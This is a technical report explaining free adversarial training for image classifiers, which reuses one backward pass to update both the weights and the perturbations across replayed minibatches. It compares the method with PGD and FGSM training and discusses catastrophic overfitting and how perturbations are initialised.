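# Free adversarial training: replaying minibatches and reusing one gradient for weights and perturbations

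## Adversarial training and why it is expensive

Free adversarial training trains an image classifier so that small, deliberate changes to a picture do not easily change the classifier's answer. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues proposed it in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) as a faster replacement for standard adversarial training, which was one of the few defences that still worked against the stronger attacks developed in 2018. They estimated that the standard method made training 3 to 30 times slower. The "free" in the name is a claim about this extra training time.

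### Adversarial examples, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a digital clock that a network labels "space heater", although no pixel has changed by more than 16 levels on a 256-level brightness scale. Networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*).

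Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of adversarial examples that also leads to the attacks described below. A purely linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the total by εmn. Each shift may be invisible, but even a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the shifts can add up to a large change. Random shifts would mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances for an attacker's small shifts to add up in the same way.

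The perturbation budget, ε, is the most by which the attacker may change any pixel value. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the budget is conveniently written as a fraction of 255, though papers often drop the denominator and write ε = 8. Experiments on small images mostly use 8/255, while those on larger images have used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. The budget is more a benchmark convention than a description of real attackers. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) say that they adopted it because it makes evaluation easier, and that realistic attackers would probably do something else.

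Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its budget. Shafahi and colleagues trained an ordinary network that had 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported 87.3% clean accuracy for a network built to resist attack. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty, all with a budget of 8/255. A different attack may succeed on an image where these failed, so each measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

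Most of the experiments use three datasets. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog and truck, with 50,000 of them for training. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes of 600 images each, which makes it harder. ImageNet is much bigger, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. It became the standard test of image recognition through an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) recounts the competition's history.

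### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L on the training images small, where the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after an attacker has done their worst to each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

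Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is the perturbation. The condition under the "max" keeps every entry of δ between −ε and ε. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation within this budget that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. The formula is appealing because it doesn't depend on a particular method of attack. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget fools the network, however an attacker searches for one.

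Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that finding the optimal perturbation is NP-hard, so every practical method uses an approximation. They also point out that the "max" is inside the average, which means that each image has its own maximisation problem and solving it for one image does not solve it for the next. The solution also depends on the weights, which change at every update, so good perturbations that were computed once and stored would soon be out of date.

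For each group of images, adversarial training first runs an attack to find approximate worst-case perturbations, then holds them fixed and updates the weights as if the perturbed images were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies holding them fixed by showing that, for smooth functions, the weight gradient at the worst-case perturbation gives a direction that lowers the min-max objective. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

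### FGSM and PGD

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues. It treats the loss as a linear function of the image near x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image says how fast the loss rises as each pixel value goes up, and for a linear function the best use of the budget is to push every value as far as it will go in whichever direction raises the loss:

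$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This single full-length step would solve the inner problem exactly if the gradient were constant throughout the perturbation budget. It is exact for logistic regression. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so the step can overshoot or go in a poor direction.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking smaller steps and looking again after each one. PGD-K takes K of them:

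$$\delta_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\big),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\Big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, the starting point δ₀ is usually chosen at random within the budget, and clipping moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The method is called projected gradient "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The steps add up to 14/255, so the attack can change direction and still reach the edge of the budget.

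To test this approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find a perturbation with a much higher loss, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand those attacks too. Experiments support the conjecture well, but nobody has proved it.

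### Counting gradient computations

Networks train on minibatches, small groups of images that together determine one update of the weights. An ordinary update takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the weights. This report counts the two passes together as one gradient computation.

Each PGD step needs the gradient with respect to the image, which also takes a forward and a backward pass through the entire network and a similar amount of computation. The steps have to run in sequence, even with more hardware, because each gradient depends on the image that the previous step produced. After K steps, the trainer still has to compute the weight gradient, so PGD-K training takes K + 1 gradient computations per weight update, compared with one for ordinary training. With seven steps, the total is eight per update, and one pass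 through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 400,000 per-image gradient computations instead of 50,000.

Kannan and colleagues give a lower estimate by multiplying ordinary training time by the number of attack steps, which leaves out the final computation for the weights. Measured times roughly match either estimate. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7 training of a comparable network, a ratio of about 6.9.

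### Why one step was not enough

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to set K to one. Training on FGSM examples takes two gradient computations per update, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported encouraging results with it in 2014. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested the network with the same attack they trained it on.

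Kurakin and colleagues applied single-step adversarial training to ImageNet, but almost all the apparent robustness was to the single-step attack used in training. That attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the trained network kept 73.9% accuracy against it, not far below its clean accuracy of 77.6%. When the same attack was applied in many small steps, the network kept only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training. Even at 2/255, the trained network did only modestly better against the multi-step attack, with 29.1% accuracy to the other network's 23.3%.

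Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how a network can do so well on one test and so badly on the other. They showed that two different kinds of network minimise the single-step training loss. One kind has a low loss everywhere within the budget, as the trainer intends. The other has a loss surface that curves so sharply around each image that the gradient there poorly predicts the loss further away. FGSM then produces weak perturbations, and the network easily classifies the perturbed images. They found signs of the second kind in Kurakin and colleagues' network. Single-step perturbations computed from its own gradients gave an error rate of 26.6%, while perturbations transferred from a different, undefended network gave 36.3%. One would expect the opposite, since an attacker who knows the network's weights should do better than one who does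 not.

Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure on CIFAR-10, where networks trained on FGSM examples at larger budgets showed no robustness to PGD. They considered FGSM a reasonable attack to train against at small budgets, where the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, named the failure catastrophic overfitting. During training, robust accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly collapses, while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a case on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in which the network gained robustness for about twenty epochs, then its accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while its accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have missed the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic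 Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 25 minibatches and found a collapse that took about 75 minibatches, roughly a fifth of an epoch.

### What multi-step training cost before 2019

Because one-step adversarial training had been discredited, training a robust network required several attack steps. On CIFAR-10, PGD-7 training of the wide network that Mądry and colleagues used took about four days on a single Titan X, a high-end graphics card of the period. Wong and colleagues later ran the same public code on their own hardware, and it took 4,966 minutes, or nearly three and a half days. These times are for one run on a dataset of very small images, and research usually takes more than one.

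Most groups lacked the computing power for adversarial training on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on multi-step examples with 50 machines and saw no benefit. Kannan and colleagues were the first to apply PGD training at that scale, using 53 Nvidia P100 processors for about six days, or some 7,600 processor-hours. Without the extra loss term they introduced, their network kept only 3.9% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. Xie and colleagues did far better with 30 attack steps per update and 128 of the newer V100 processors, which took 38 hours to train one network and 52 to train a deeper one. They went through the data 110 times with 31 gradient computations per update, which amounts to more than four billion gradient computations on single images. Ordinary training on the same schedule would need about 140 million. Kannan's and Xie's groups both trained against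 targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with later results for attacks that accept any wrong answer.

The absolute figures are now out of date. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 100 epochs in 6,954 seconds, a little under two hours. But multi-step training remains slow relative to other methods. Plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds in the same benchmark, less than a third as long, and Pan and Yao still put multi-step training at an order of magnitude more computation than ordinary training.

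In 2019, there was one way to reduce the computation in adversarial training without weakening the attack. The backward pass that updates the weights can also produce the gradient with respect to the image with almost no extra computation, but PGD training does not use that gradient.

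## One backward pass for two updates

In free adversarial training, Shafahi and colleagues compute two gradients in every backward pass, one with respect to the weights and one with respect to the image. They use the first to update the weights and the second, which PGD training leaves unused, to update the perturbation. This double use of one pass is called gradient recycling.

### What backpropagation already computes

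A network processes an image layer by layer. In a simple layer, numbered l, it multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W to get a, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to get the input of the next layer. The first input, h₀, is the perturbed image x + δ. The backward pass starts at the loss and works down towards the image. If e is the gradient of the loss with respect to a, then each layer requires two products:

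$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_l} = e_l\, h_{l-1}^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{l-1}} = W_l^{\top} e_l$$

The first product is the weight gradient. The second goes to the layer below, which uses it to compute its own e. Ordinary training skips the second product at the bottom layer because there are no weights below it to update. Computing it anyway gives the gradient with respect to the perturbed image. The image and the perturbation δ enter the network only as a sum, so this is also the gradient with respect to δ.

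In a deep network, one extra product at the bottom adds very little computation. The network in the group's public CIFAR code, defined in *free_model.py*, has a first layer that turns 3 colour channels into 16, while the widest later layers turn 640 channels into 640. Based on these layer sizes, the extra product takes about 440,000 multiplications per image, compared with about 20 billion for the forward and backward passes together.

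PGD-7 training runs eight backward passes for each weight update. It uses the first seven only to get image gradients and the eighth only to get a weight gradient, although each pass could have supplied both.

### One step per pass, and replay

Reusing one backward pass for both updates isn't enough to build a strong attack. The pass gives one image gradient, which allows one perturbation step, and that step comes too late for the current weight update because the weight gradient was computed with the old perturbation. If training then moved on to the next minibatch as usual, the network would never train on the new perturbation with the image it was computed for. Taking more perturbation steps before moving on would require more backward passes, as in PGD training.

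Shafahi and colleagues address this by training on the same minibatch m times in a row. Each replay updates the weights, as in normal training, and also moves the perturbation by one step. The second replay therefore trains on a perturbation that includes one step computed from the image itself, the third on one that includes two, and so on. With m = 2, the method is close to FGSM training, because the perturbation used to train on each image includes at most one such step before the minibatch changes.

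Replaying every minibatch m times would make training m times longer, so free adversarial training also divides the number of passes over the data by m. This keeps the number of weight updates and gradient computations the same as in ordinary training. Each image appears in fewer separate passes, which can lower the network's clean accuracy if m is large.

### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are the training images with their labels, the budget ε, the learning rate τ, the replay count m, and N, the number of epochs that ordinary training would run. In the notation used so far, Free-m is:

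```
1   initialise the weights θ; set δ = 0
2   for each of N/m passes over the data:
3       for each minibatch B:
4           repeat m times:
5               g_θ = average over B of ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)
6               g_x = ∇x L(θ, x + δ, y), for each image in B
7               θ = θ − τ · g_θ
8               δ = clip(δ + ε · sign(g_x), −ε, ε)
```

Line 1 sets δ to zero once, before the loops begin, so each later minibatch starts from the perturbation left by the previous one. Lines 2 to 4 divide the number of passes over the data by m and replay each minibatch m times.

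Lines 5 and 6 share one forward and one backward pass. The weight gradient is an average over the minibatch because all the images share the same weights, while each image has its own gradient because it has its own perturbation. Both gradients are computed at the old weights and the old perturbation, so the order of lines 7 and 8 doesn't matter.

The step in line 8 has size ε, the full perturbation budget, whereas Mądry and colleagues' PGD steps on CIFAR-10 were a quarter of the budget. Since δ starts at zero, each of its entries can only be −ε, 0 or +ε. An entry at −ε or +ε stays there if the next step has the same sign and returns to zero if the sign reverses, so it needs two steps to reach the opposite edge.

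PGD training uses the same operations in a different order. It repeats the equivalent of lines 6 and 8 K times with the weights fixed, then performs lines 5 and 7 once. Its weight update uses a perturbation close to the worst case for the current weights, which is the situation Danskin's theorem describes. Free training updates the weights without first completing the search for a worst case, so the theorem gives it less support.

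### A worked example

A classifier with two inputs is small enough to follow by hand. It has weights w = (−0.02, 1), and the image is x = (0.5, 0.2) with label +1. The budget is 0.1 and so is the learning rate. The loss is the logistic loss,

$$L = \log\!\left(1 + e^{-w\cdot(x+\delta)}\right)$$

and its two gradients are

$$\nabla_w L = -s\,(x+\delta), \qquad \nabla_x L = -s\,w, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,w\cdot(x+\delta)}}$$

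The factor s is always positive, so each entry of the image gradient has the opposite sign to the corresponding weight. The attacker should therefore raise inputs with negative weights and lower inputs with positive weights.

In the first replay, δ is zero and the classifier's score, w · x, is 0.19, so s is about 0.453. The weight gradient is (−0.226, −0.091), and a step against it moves the weights to (0.003, 1.009). The image gradient from the same pass is (0.009, −0.453), so δ becomes (+0.1, −0.1). This is the worst perturbation for the old weights, but the first weight has changed from negative to positive.

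The table lists all three replays. Its last column shows the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget could cause at that replay's weights.

| Replay | Weights before the update | δ used | Signs of the image gradient | δ after the update | Loss | Highest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.020, 1.000) | (0, 0) | (+, −) | (+0.1, −0.1) | 0.603 | 0.650 |
| 2 | (0.003, 1.009) | (+0.1, −0.1) | (−, −) | (0, −0.1) | 0.643 | 0.643 |
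| 3 | (0.031, 1.014) | (0, −0.1) | (−, −) | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.636 | 0.638 |

The first entry of δ has the wrong sign throughout the second replay. The image gradient now has the right sign, but one step only brings the entry back to zero, where it stays for the third replay. It reaches −0.1 after the third weight update, when the replays are over and the next minibatch is due. The weights are then (0.055, 1.019). Each perturbation step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update, so the perturbation lags behind the weights. The lag is longer when an entry has to reverse, because that takes two steps.

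The lag has little effect on the loss here. The wrong sign in the second replay lowers the loss by about 0.0003, and the zero in the third lowers it by about 0.0015. The larger gap in the first replay, 0.047, comes from starting with no perturbation. The lag's effect is small because the first weight changed sign by passing through zero, and an input hardly affects the loss while its weight is near zero. In a real network, small errors across thousands of pixel values could add up to more.

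PGD-2 training with steps of 0.1 would also compute three gradients, but it would use the first two only for the attack. Starting from δ = 0, it would hold the weights at (−0.02, 1) for both attack steps. The first step would move δ to (+0.1, −0.1), the exact worst case for those weights, and the second would leave δ there. The third gradient would then update the weights to (0.009, 1.005). PGD-2 therefore makes one weight update, on an exact worst case, while Free-3 makes three, the first of them on the clean image.

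### Do the image gradients settle down?

Free training depends on a slightly outdated image gradient being a good substitute for a fresh one. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer called the idea simple and elegant and was surprised that it works so well. Another saw no other contribution in the paper but thought the idea could greatly benefit research on robustness.

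When a reviewer asked for intuition about why the method works, the researchers replied with a measurement of how many entries in the image gradient kept the same sign from one replay to the next. Two unrelated patterns of signs would match on about half of their entries. The researchers reported that the perturbation updates became almost identical after three replays. They described the first replay as a coarse approximation of true adversarial training, and said that later replays behave more and more like it.

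A first-order approximation suggests why the signs settle. Let g be the image gradient at one replay and g′ the image gradient at the next. If δ changes by Δδ and the weights change by Δθ in between, then

$$g' - g \;\approx\; \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x^2}\,\Delta\delta \;+\; \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x\,\partial\theta}\,\Delta\theta$$

The first term is the effect of moving the perturbation, which is also present in PGD. The second is the effect of moving the weights and is specific to free training. It is proportional to the learning rate, so it tends to be small, especially late in training when the learning rate is low. The first term can be large at the start, because the perturbation moves by up to the full budget. Once most entries of δ have reached an edge and stayed there, the first term is close to zero, so the image gradient should change little.

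The measurement supports the claim that outdated gradients are usable. If two successive gradients have nearly the same signs, stepping along the older one gives nearly the same perturbation as the newer one, so changing the weights between steps does little damage.

A high share of matching gradient signs is weaker evidence that the perturbations are close to the worst case. A perturbation that has stopped moving gives stable gradients whether or not a better one exists within the budget. In the worked example, the signs match on one of two entries between the first and second replays, and on both between the second and third. Yet the third replay uses the perturbation (0, −0.1), while the worst case is (−0.1, −0.1). A direct test would be to run a long PGD attack at the same weights and compare the losses. The share of matching signs also counts every pixel equally, including pixels that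 barely affect the loss.

With m = 4, the network makes three of its four weight updates on a minibatch during the first three replays, while the image gradients are still changing. Their later agreement therefore cannot fully explain the resulting robustness.

### Counting updates on ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images. With 256 images per minibatch, one pass over the data takes 5,005 minibatches, the last with only 143 images. The PyTorch code that Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) released for ImageNet starts from an ordinary schedule of 90 epochs and a default replay count of 4. It divides 90 by 4 and rounds the result, 22.5, up to 23 passes.

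| | Passes over the data | Updates per minibatch | Weight updates | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 90 epochs | 90 | 1 | 450,450 | 450,450 |
| Ordinary training, 92 epochs | 92 | 1 | 460,460 | 460,460 |
| Free-4 | 23 | 4 | 460,460 | 460,460 |
| PGD-2 training, 90 epochs | 90 | 1 | 450,450 | 1,351,350 |

Free-4 does exactly as many updates as 92 ordinary epochs, about 2% more than the original schedule because of rounding. By comparison, even a two-step PGD attack triples the computation.

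Free training uses each photograph as many times as 92 ordinary epochs would, but with fewer random crops. Training on ImageNet usually takes a new random crop of each photograph in every epoch and sometimes flips it left to right, so that the network doesn't learn the exact pixels. The released code makes the crop when it loads a minibatch, before the replays begin, so all four replays use the same one. Over the full schedule, the network trains on 23 random crops of each photograph instead of 92. The perturbation changes between replays, but only within the budget.

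### Where the code differs from the pseudocode

Both public versions store a separate perturbation for each position in the minibatch, although the pseudocode writes δ as a single object. The seventh image in a minibatch therefore starts with the perturbation from the seventh image in the previous one, even though the two images are unrelated. The CIFAR version in *free_model.py* keeps these perturbations in the same kind of trainable variable as the network's weights, starting from zero. It applies weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, to the network's weights but not to the perturbations.

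The pseudocode limits only δ, but the code also clips the perturbed image to the range of real pixel values, which is 0 to 1 in the ImageNet version and 0 to 255 in the CIFAR version. In the ImageNet code, this clipping can stop parts of the perturbation from updating. If a pixel is already at full brightness and the inherited perturbation would brighten it further, clipping cancels the change. A small change in that entry of δ would then make no difference to the image, so its gradient is zero. The update uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the entry stays the same for all the remaining replays, even if darkening the pixel would raise the loss. The PGD attack that the same code uses to test a trained network avoids this problem because it clips the image after each step and computes the next gradient from the result. The problem affects only pixels within ε of black or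 white.

Line 7 of the pseudocode is plain gradient descent. The ImageNet code adds weight decay and momentum, so each update also includes 0.9 times the previous update direction. A gradient from the first replay still has about 73% of its original influence by the fourth. Free training computes that first gradient on a perturbation left over from other images, so part of the mismatch carries over into later updates. The code also cuts the learning rate to a tenth every 8 passes, rather than every 30 epochs, to match the smaller number of passes.

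None of these differences changes the main idea. In the ImageNet code, one backward call computes both gradients, and a few lines then update the perturbation and the weights. But someone reimplementing the method from the pseudocode alone would have to make several choices that could affect accuracy.

### The precursor in universal adversarial training

Much of the design comes from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, studied universal perturbations, which are single patterns that make a network misclassify many different images. To train a network to resist them, they wrote the objective as

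$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

The maximum is now outside the average, so there is only one δ to find for the whole dataset. The trainer can keep one perturbation throughout training and improve it a little with each minibatch, instead of starting a new attack every time.

The 2018 algorithm updates the weights once on each minibatch and then moves δ by ε along the sign of the average image gradient. It has no inner loop, but it computes the image gradient after changing the weights, so each minibatch needs two separate gradient computations. This is consistent with the paper's estimate that PGD-7 training is four times slower. A revised version from November 2019 computes both updates in one backward pass and describes free training as an expansion of the approach.

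Universal training also gave networks some resistance to attacks designed for individual images, although they were never trained on such attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Shafahi and colleagues measured 17.2% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. A network trained on FGSM examples with a similar amount of computation had 0.0%, and a PGD-trained network had 45.8%. When they replaced the sign step for δ with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry, robust accuracy against the same attack fell to 2.57%.

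Like universal training, free training uses a sign step of length ε and keeps the perturbation throughout training. But it replaces the single shared perturbation with one for each position in the minibatch, and updates each using its own image's gradient instead of the average. Replaying the minibatch gives each perturbation time to adapt to its image. Carrying δ over to the next minibatch was natural in universal training because every image shared it, but in free training each new image starts with a perturbation from a different image.

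## The perturbation carried from one minibatch to the next

Shafahi and colleagues describe the carry-over as a warm start, a search that begins from the result of an earlier one. Warm starts normally help when the old problem resembles the new one, but here the two images are unrelated, so it is not obvious why a perturbation built for one should help with the next.

The old pattern might still be partly adversarial for the new image, as a universal perturbation would be. Or its content might not matter, as long as the search does not start from zero. Comparing the old pattern with random noise as a starting point can distinguish these explanations.

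### Resetting the perturbation to zero

In reply to a reviewer, the free training researchers described trying other starting points for δ on CIFAR-10 with m = 2. Resetting δ to zero before each new minibatch left the network with only 3.72% accuracy against a PGD attack. The published Free-2 network, which carries the perturbation over, keeps 33.92% against 20-step PGD. Starting each minibatch from fresh random noise made the network about as robust as carrying the perturbation over, though they gave no figure.

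After a reset, the first replay trains on clean images and the second trains on FGSM examples computed with the weights from one update earlier. Free-2 with resets therefore resembles FGSM training with half of the weight updates on clean images, and it fails in a similar way.

The researchers attributed the failure to gradient masking, where the gradient at an image no longer points towards nearby adversarial examples. An FGSM attack that began with a random step easily broke the network, which supports this explanation. They described the carried-over perturbation as partly random, so the first gradient is computed near the clean image rather than at it.

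The starting point probably matters less when m is larger. If the gradient at some entry of δ keeps the same sign, that entry reaches the correct edge of the budget after one step from zero and after at most two steps from anywhere else. From the third replay on, δ would then be the same whatever it started from. Gradients do change during the first few replays, so δ will not be exactly the same. But the figure of 3.72% comes from the setting where the starting point has the most influence, so it is weak evidence of what a reset would do at m = 8.

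### Starting points in FGSM training

Wong and colleagues ran a similar comparison without replays or gradient recycling. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples, set both the perturbation budget and the step size to 8/255, and varied only the perturbation's starting point. They attacked each network with 50-step PGD from ten random starts and averaged the results over three training runs. Starting the perturbation at zero during training gave 0.00% robust accuracy. Starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation gave 42.37%, and starting from uniform random noise gave 44.01%. Clean accuracy was 85% to 86% in all three cases.

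Wong and colleagues concluded that a non-zero start is the main reason for the success, whatever the starting perturbation contains. The results fit this conclusion well, because if the old perturbation helped by being partly adversarial for the new images, it should have done better than random noise, and it did slightly worse. They based fast single-step training, or FGSM-RS, on this result. It starts from random noise and takes one FGSM step. Lengthening that step to 10/255 raised robust accuracy to 46.06%.

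A non-zero start seems to matter because it prevents collapse. Zero-start training also produces robust networks for a while. When Wong and colleagues stopped the zero-start run just before it collapsed, the network had 38.86% robust accuracy, only a few points below the other two. Its clean accuracy was much lower than theirs, at 71.14%, because training was incomplete.

Starting from random noise may only postpone the collapse. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, trained for 110 epochs on CIFAR-10. FGSM collapsed at about epoch 20 when it started from zero and at about epoch 74 when it started from random noise (FGSM-RS). Two-step PGD did not collapse. They pointed out that two-step PGD is much like FGSM started from the adversarial perturbation that the first step produces. This suggested that a better starting point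 than noise might exist, and that old perturbations could supply it without extra gradient computations.

To test this, Jia and colleagues compared starting from the previous minibatch's perturbations with starting from those made for the same images one epoch earlier. If matching perturbations to images mattered, the second choice should have been clearly better. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, the best networks had 47.47% robust accuracy with the previous minibatch's perturbations and 47.94% with the images' own. At the end of training, the previous minibatch's perturbations were ahead, 47.17% to 46.83%. Neither choice led to collapse. Starting from an accumulated record of each image's past gradients did better, at 49.00%, so an image's own history may help.

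All of these runs also used a loss term that penalised differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and at the final perturbation. The comparison therefore shows that the match made little difference when this term was present, but not that the starting point alone prevented collapse.

*Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) gives transferability as the inspiration for reusing old perturbations, meaning that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Transferability is a good reason to reuse an image's own perturbation after the weights have changed, but a weaker reason to apply that perturbation to a different image.

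### Three values per entry

Wong and colleagues went further and argued that training examples need to span the entire perturbation budget. FGSM from a zero start changes each pixel value only by −ε, 0 or +ε, and they suggested that a network trained this way becomes robust only at those values. As evidence, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tended to lie further inside the budget than those against a robust network, which were mostly near the edge.

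They also retested an older method by Tramèr and colleagues on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That method moves each pixel value by ε/2 in a random direction and then by ε/2 along the gradient sign, so the total change is again −ε, 0 or +ε. Its robust accuracy averaged 34.58% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Replacing the random start with uniform noise over the whole budget raised the average to 72.92%. Using a full step of ε as well raised it to 86.21% and cut the standard deviation to less than one point.

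Free training tests this claim because its perturbations are just as restricted. They start at zero and move in steps of ε, so after clipping, each entry can only be −ε, 0 or +ε throughout training, including across minibatches. Only pixels close to black or white can change by an amount between 0 and ε. Wong and colleagues blamed the same three perturbation values for the failure of earlier methods, yet on CIFAR-10 with m = 8, free training gives about the same robust accuracy as PGD-7 training.

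Wong and colleagues' results also count against the claim. If their run with the previous minibatch's perturbation began from zero, as free training does, the perturbation's entries had the same three values, and the run still reached 42.37%. Their recommended FGSM-RS setting does not span the budget either, because a random start between −ε and ε followed by a step of 1.25ε always leaves an entry at least ε/4 from zero. This setting produced a more robust model than a step of ε, which can end anywhere in the budget.

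Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the claim by running PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they moved every entry of the finished perturbation to −ε or +ε, so the network trained only on corners of the budget. Over five runs, robust accuracy averaged 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. They concluded that diversity is not crucial and that finding a good corner by iterative search matters more. The attack still computed gradients inside the budget on its way to the corner, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from taking gradients at varied points.

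Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, raised a similar objection to free training itself. They argued that full-size steps reach only the budget's corners and parts of its surface, and that replaying a minibatch reaches no new points unless most pixel values are close to the clipping boundary. Their description is nearly right. For an image with two pixel values, free training can reach only the four corners, the middle of each side and the centre.

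Liu and colleagues' alternative takes one smaller step per epoch, starting from the previous epoch's perturbed image, and returns to the clean image after a fixed number of epochs. In one setting, it takes 20 steps of ε/10. As evidence against free training, they plotted how trained networks represent MNIST images internally. In the network trained with free training, multi-step adversarial examples formed small groups away from the clean images of their class, while in the network trained with their own method, the two blended together. But their method also changes how often each image appears and when the attack restarts, so we can't conclude from the plots that step size caused the difference.

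The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results may both be right. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. At 0.3, the three values are so far apart that the loss can change a lot between them. At 8/255 they are close together, and a network that resists attacks at the corners seems to resist attacks in between as well.

Large gaps do not always lead to failure. Pan starts each entry at −ε/2 or +ε/2 at random and takes a full step of ε, so each entry can only be ±ε/2 or ±ε after clipping. The method reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack. Wong and colleagues had earlier got 26.53% on MNIST with the same start and step. Pan's method has other protections, including two extra loss terms and a rule that resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops. Without that rule, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed.

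### Shorter perturbations or noisier ones

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a different reason why random starts help. FGSM treats the loss as linear, and the error of this approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Zero-start FGSM always produces the greatest length the budget allows. A random start often points the wrong way, so the step has to undo part of it and the final perturbation is shorter. For a step size α of at most 2ε and an image with d pixel values, they showed that the average squared length is

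$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}\right)$$

This is two thirds of the FGSM value at α = ε and 79% at α = 1.25ε. At α = 2ε it equals the FGSM value, because a step that long takes every entry to the edge wherever it started. This matches Wong and colleagues' finding that robust accuracy fell to 0.00% with a random start and a step of 16/255.

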